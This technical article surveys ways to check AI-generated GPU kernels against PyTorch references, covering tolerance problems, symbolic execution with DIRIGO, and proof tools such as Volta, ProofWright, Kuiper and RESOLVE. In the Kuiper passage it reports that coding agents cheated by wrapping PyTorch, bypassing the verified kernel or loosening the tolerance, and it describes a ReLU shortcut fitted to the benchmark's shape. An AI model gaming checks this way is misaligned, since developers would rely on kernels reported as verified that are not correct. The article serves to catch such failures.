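The first task, Mamba2ReturnY, takes exponentials of running sums of random parameters. These sums are unbounded, so some outputs reach 10^20, and the fp32 reference is outside the tolerance at 352 positions. The second, UNetSoftmax, repeatedly applies batch normalisation to the output of a softmax. The softmax values barely vary, and the normalisation magnifies their rounding errors along with the real differences. Here the reference is outside the tolerance at 9,379 positions.

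A kernel that repeats PyTorch's operations in the same order will make the same rounding errors and pass both tasks, while a more accurate kernel can fail. Switching to an fp64 reference doesn't solve this, because ordinary fp32 kernels would then fail too. The Mamba task may be fixable, since the code it comes from labels the relevant function as unstable, and a more careful formula could reduce the error.

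The stricter checker by Zhang and colleagues still includes both tasks. Its filter removes a test only if the reference crashes or returns a NaN or an infinity, and 10^20 is finite in fp32. Benchmark maintainers could find such tasks by running every reference in both fp32 and fp64 and checking whether the results differ by more than their own tolerance.

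## Proving a kernel equivalent to its reference

Better inputs and tighter tolerances catch more faults, but a test covers only the inputs it runs. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) points out that anyone could write a softmax kernel that works normally unless its input contains one hidden value. Random tensors would almost never contain that value. Ruling out such a kernel requires reasoning about its code for every possible input.

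No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, as Ouyang and colleagues noted when they defended random testing. Machine-learning kernels are easier to check because their tensor shapes are usually fixed and their loops run a known number of times, whatever the data. A tool can write out every step of such a kernel and compare the result with the reference.

### Running a program on symbols

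Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. For an input element x, the reference ReLU produces the formula "0 if x < 0, otherwise x". GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut returns its input unchanged at the benchmark's shape, so it produces the formula "x". The tool passes both formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that meet logical and arithmetic conditions. Here the condition is that the two formulas differ, and the solver returns an example such as x = −1, which exposes the bug even if nobody thought to test negative numbers.

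A correct kernel might compute (x + |x|)/2 instead. If x is negative, both formulas give 0, and otherwise both give x. The solver reports that no value of x makes them differ, which proves they are equivalent for all inputs. On harder formulas, the solver can also run out of time or stop without an answer.

### How DIRIGO works

An output tensor can have millions of elements, each with its own formula. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, therefore check one output position at a time. An ordinary test takes one input and checks every output position, while their tool, DIRIGO, takes one output position and checks it for every input. They expect most bugs to affect many positions, so a few positions should be enough. DIRIGO works in four steps:

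1. It runs the PyTorch reference and the optimised program, and records every PyTorch operation and kernel launch. It repeats this with different data to confirm that the sequence stays the same.
2. It matches the inputs and outputs of the two recordings and removes operations that both programs perform identically at the start.
3. It turns each kernel's compiled code into formulas. Thread and block numbers are symbols too, so one symbolic run can stand for millions of threads. Where threads take different branches, DIRIGO splits the run, and the median kernel needs only three such groups. This step also finds races and out-of-bounds accesses.
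4. It picks an output position and works backwards through the formulas until only input elements remain. The solver Z3 then searches for an input that makes the two programs differ at that position.

If Z3 finds a difference, DIRIGO searches for an input that makes the difference large and runs both real programs on that input. The difference counts as a bug only if it also appears in the real programs' outputs.

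The formulas treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. DIRIGO can therefore accept a kernel that adds in a different order from the reference, but it cannot detect a loss of precision.

### A bug hidden by GELU

One level 2 task applies a convolution, takes the smallest of 16 channels at each position, adds up the 64 values in each column, applies GELU and adds a bias. A generated kernel fuses the minimum and the sum. Its threads repeatedly halve the number of partial sums, and the last 32 threads add up what remains. The halving loop stops one step early, with 64 partial sums instead of 32, so the kernel omits half of the values.

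In random tests, the kernel's outputs are almost identical to the reference's. With the benchmark's inputs, the convolution's outputs are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the smallest of 16 such values is typically about −0.23. The correct sum is therefore about −14.7, and the kernel's sum is about −7.3. GELU is almost flat in this range and maps both sums to within a trillionth of zero.

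The error exceeds KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 only if the kernel's sum is above about −2.7. Biberstein and colleagues sampled 400,000 outputs, and the sum never rose above −3.7. The largest difference between the programs was 0.0005. (That is five times KernelBench's later fp32 tolerance, so the newer setting might have caught this bug.)

Z3 also searches atypical inputs. If every minimum were 0.1, for example, the correct sum would be 6.4 and the kernel's sum would be 3.2. GELU hardly changes positive numbers of that size, so the outputs would differ by about 3.2.

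### The 600 bugs

Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 level 2 programs from the archive of the AI CUDA Engineer, the system whose reported speedups Sakana AI had to correct. All had passed KernelBench's test. DIRIGO spent at most two minutes per program building the formulas and four minutes checking positions.

| Outcome | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 600 | 8.6% |
| Correct at every position checked (at least five) | 3,341 | 47.8% |
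| Ran out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Unsupported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

The 8.6% is a share of all programs, including those without a verdict. Of the 3,941 programs with a verdict, 15.2% were buggy. The 600 exclude another 221 differences that DIRIGO found but could not reproduce on the real programs. But the archive contains many near-copies. The bugs come from 68 tasks, and three of those tasks account for 135 bugs.

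The next table groups the bugs and shows how many NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer also flagged.

| Type of bug | Programs | Flagged by the sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong synchronisation | 220 | 220 |
| Wrong exchange of values within a warp | 73 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds or uninitialised memory | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong computation | 226 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 295 |

Developers don't need DIRIGO for the synchronisation bugs, since the sanitizer found them all. DIRIGO is most useful for the last row, where the sanitizer missed 223 of the 226 buggy programs. Those 226 are the only programs for which DIRIGO produced an input with a clearly wrong output. The other 374 break the rules of CUDA, but some may still return the right numbers on current GPUs. Programs with a demonstrated wrong answer make up 3.2% of the total, or 5.7% of those with a verdict.

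DIRIGO is fast enough to use during development. It found 93.2% of the bugs within a minute and 97.3% within two. Recording the programs took most of that time, a median of 18 seconds, while the search took a median of 1.9 seconds.

The first position checked exposed 218 of the 226 wrong computations, and in 213 of them every sampled position was wrong. Biberstein and colleagues consider this strong evidence that bugs affect many positions, but their sample is biased towards such bugs. It contains only bugs that DIRIGO found within its time limit, and a bug that affects only a few positions could easily remain among the 3,341 programs that seemed correct.

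The order in which DIRIGO checks positions helps it find rare bugs. It starts with those written by the first and last threads of the first and last blocks, then covers each branch of the code. The rarest bug it found affects about one position in 1,000. DIRIGO reached it after 1,289 positions, while a sequential search had not reached it after 9,083.

A check proves a program equivalent to its reference only if it covers every position, and 1,646 programs passed such a check. Based on short runs with 40 processor threads, the researchers project that the full check could be finished within an hour for 58% of the programs without a known bug, but would take seven years for the slowest.

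### Volta, ProofWright and Kuiper

Three other projects prove more than DIRIGO's quick search does, each with different assumptions.

| | Volta | ProofWright | Kuiper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | two CUDA kernels compute the same function, without races or deadlocks | no races or invalid memory accesses; for a few kernels, also the right function | no races or invalid memory accesses, and the right function |
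| Main assumption | every block behaves like the first | the caller meets conditions that a language model wrote | the verifier and the translation to CUDA are correct |
| Rounding | ignored | ignored | ignored for most tasks, exact for simple ones |
| Speed of the kernels | unchanged | unchanged | not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA |
| Who checks the specification | the user, who supplies a trusted CUDA kernel | the researchers, by hand | a human reviewer |

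Volta, the tool presented in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), runs each kernel's threads on symbols, one thread at a time, and switches threads at barriers. It records which threads read and write each memory cell, and reports a race if two threads use the same cell without a barrier between them and at least one writes to it. If there is no race or deadlock, every order of threads leads to the same formulas, so running one order is enough. The researchers checked the key step of this argument with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

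Softmax formulas contain exponentials, and Z3 gave up on those from FlashAttention. Volta instead rewrites both formulas into a standard form and compares them. It proved three versions of FlashAttention equivalent to plain attention in about 160 seconds each. (Biberstein and colleagues describe Volta as closed-source and dependent on Z3, but the August 2026 version has public code and its own solver.)

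Volta also works on generated code. A language model had improved a convolution kernel over 13 rounds until it ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch, and Volta proved it equivalent to a simple kernel in 46 seconds.

That proof covers only the first block, though. The output has 302,500 columns and each block computes up to 128 of them, so the last block in a row computes only 36. The proof would miss a typical boundary bug there. Volta also requires both kernels to divide the work into blocks the same way, and it can't handle square roots, which most normalisation layers need.

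*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) uses a language model to help write the proofs. An existing verifier, VerCors, needs annotations that specify which threads may read or write each memory location. The model writes them, VerCors checks them, and the model revises them if the check fails. Of 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for level 1, the method proved that 74 have no races or invalid memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel. For another 17, the annotations looked reasonable but the solver that VerCors uses failed to complete the proof.

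If the model writes a wrong annotation, the proof normally fails, so the mistake does no harm. But the model also writes the conditions for calling the kernel safely, such as a block size of 256 threads. The proof applies only to launches that meet these conditions, so someone has to check separately that the program's launch meets them.

ProofWright proved for only 14 kernels that they compute the right function, and all 14 perform simple operations in which each thread computes one output. A conventional program first translates the PyTorch code into a definition for the theorem prover Rocq. The language model then writes a second definition to describe the CUDA kernel and proves the two equal. Finally, the model turns the second definition into a condition, and VerCors checks that the kernel's code satisfies it.

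No tool checks that last translation, so the researchers compared the conditions with the definitions by hand. Their published ReLU example contains an error in this translation. The Rocq definition is (x + |x|)/2, but both the VerCors condition and the kernel compute x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. VerCors would accept the kernel because it meets the condition. This may be a misprint, but it shows how the method could verify an incorrect program, which Chatterjee and colleagues say cannot happen. Testing a single positive number would expose the error.

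Kuiper is a language for writing a kernel together with its proof. The developer specifies what the output must be, a verifier checks the proof, and another tool translates the program into CUDA. Martínez and Sorensen had coding agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write Kuiper versions of all 100 KernelBench level 1 tasks. The agents first wrote each kernel and ran KernelBench's test, then added the specification and proof. When a proof failed, the verifier's output showed the missing step. All 100 kernels also pass KernelBench's test at the stricter tolerance of 0.0001.

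For simple operations such as ReLU, the proof covers the exact floating-point result. The paper's text reports 14 such tasks, but its appendix marks 22. For the rest, including every matrix multiplication and convolution, the proof establishes only that the result approximates the right real-number formula, without bounding the error.

Some agents also tried to cheat by writing wrappers that called PyTorch, bypassed the verified kernel or tested it with a looser tolerance. Martínez and Sorensen banned these wrappers, scanned the code for commands that skip a proof, and had a person review every solution. The review matters because an agent could also write a specification that is too weak. People can feasibly read the specifications because they are much shorter than kernels and many tasks can share one. A few technical proofs about memory are still missing, and small pieces of unverified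 CPU code connect the kernels to the benchmark.

### Proofs about a simpler copy

The fastest kernels use hardware features that verifiers don't yet cover. In October 2026, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues proposed a way to connect such kernels to Kuiper:

1. Their tool, RESOLVE, delays selected memory accesses while the kernel runs, and compares all of memory with an undisturbed run. Any difference means that the result depends on timing. The median kernel takes 88 seconds to test.
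2. A language model rewrites the kernel and the reference as simpler programs with as little concurrency as possible. RESOLVE accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the original's bit for bit in every test.
3. The model translates both simple programs into Kuiper and proves that they meet the same specification. It writes the specification from the reference alone, so the new kernel can't influence it.

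RESOLVE found two incorrect kernels among KernelBench solutions that had passed the usual test. It also found four previously unknown problems, including two clear bugs, in three "mega-kernels", which run an entire model in a single launch. Repairs changed speed by less than 2% in three of the four cases.

The proof applies to the simple copies, and only tests connect them to the fast kernel. If the kernel is wrong for one rare value and the rewrite leaves out the faulty branch, the tests and the proof can both succeed. The tests are still much stricter than a comparison with a tolerance because they require exact equality. For the same reason, RESOLVE rejects correct kernels whose results vary with the order of atomic additions. In a set of 100 generated kernels, only one used floating-point atomic additions.

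### What exact arithmetic leaves out

A checker that followed the rules of floating-point arithmetic would reject many correct kernels for adding in a different order. Like the developers and specialised compilers that optimise tensor programs, Driscoll and colleagues therefore treat the values as real numbers. Their own examples show which faults this choice can hide:

- **Lost precision.** Volta treats a conversion from fp32 to fp16 as if it left the number unchanged. It would call a kernel equivalent to its reference even if the kernel rounded every input to fp16.
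- **Overflow.** Volta proves a plain softmax equivalent to one that subtracts the row's largest value first. For the row (100, 0, 0, 0) in fp32, exp(100) overflows, so the plain version computes ∞/∞ and returns NaN. The other version correctly returns 1.
- **NaNs and infinities.** Volta proves that an attention kernel may skip masked positions instead of multiplying them by zero. If a skipped value is infinite, the multiplication gives NaN and the two kernels disagree.

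Kuiper's approximate specifications have a similar gap. In one level 1 task, each output is a sum of 1,048,576 products. A kernel that added them from left to right differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5 and failed KernelBench's test. Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as being of order one, but with inputs between 0 and 1 they must be near 262,000, so the largest error is about 0.02%. The agents then used Kahan summation, which tracks each rounding error and corrects for it. This reduced the difference to about 0.03, the spacing between fp32 numbers near 262,000. Both versions meet the same specification, so even a verified kernel needs a numerical test.

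Shi's tool comes closest to a proof about rounding. It derives an error limit for every output element, normally by treating rounding errors as random, but a second mode uses worst-case limits instead. In that mode, the guarantee covers every order of addition that the precision plan allows, though it still depends on the hardware behaving as measured. The tool reports "inconclusive" if it can't rule out problems such as overflow.

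Shi's guarantee applies to one test input at a time, whereas a real-number proof covers all inputs but doesn't account for rounding. Using both would cover much more than either alone. Driscoll and colleagues note that reordering can cause huge errors on contrived inputs, so a single error limit for all inputs would be too loose to help.

### Random algebraic checks

Evaluating both formulas at random points in exact arithmetic takes less work than a proof, but it can miss a difference. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of degree d agree with a probability of at most d/S when each input is drawn at random from S possible values. Computing with whole numbers modulo a large prime avoids rounding. Matrix multiplication has degree 2, so with a prime near two billion, the chance of missing a difference is at most about one in a billion.

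MIRAGE, an optimiser for tensor programs, uses an identity test that also handles division and exponentials. Driscoll and colleagues object that this test, unlike their own method, lacks a proof of soundness.

Freivalds' check tests whether C = AB without multiplying A by B. The tester draws a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes with probability at most one half, so 20 vectors reduce the chance to about one in a million. For 4096 × 4096 matrices, each vector takes about 100 million operations, compared with 137 billion for the full product. A GPU can compute the full product in milliseconds, so the check is most useful when there is no trusted reference to compare against.

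A compiled fp32 kernel can't compute modulo a prime, but small whole numbers can also allow an exact comparison. If a tester fills two matrices with random whole numbers from −8 to 8, a sum of 4,096 products stays within ±262,144, so fp32 can represent every partial sum exactly. A correct kernel with an fp32 accumulator must then match the reference exactly, whatever order it adds in and even if it rounds its inputs to fp16.

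Each entry has 17 possible values, so a faulty kernel that computes a different polynomial of degree 2 matches the reference at an affected position with a probability of at most 2/17, or 12%. With five independent draws, the bound falls to about one in 44,000. The test would expose a dropped term or a wrong index that a tolerance hides, but it doesn't work for softmax, GELU and other operations whose results are not whole numbers.
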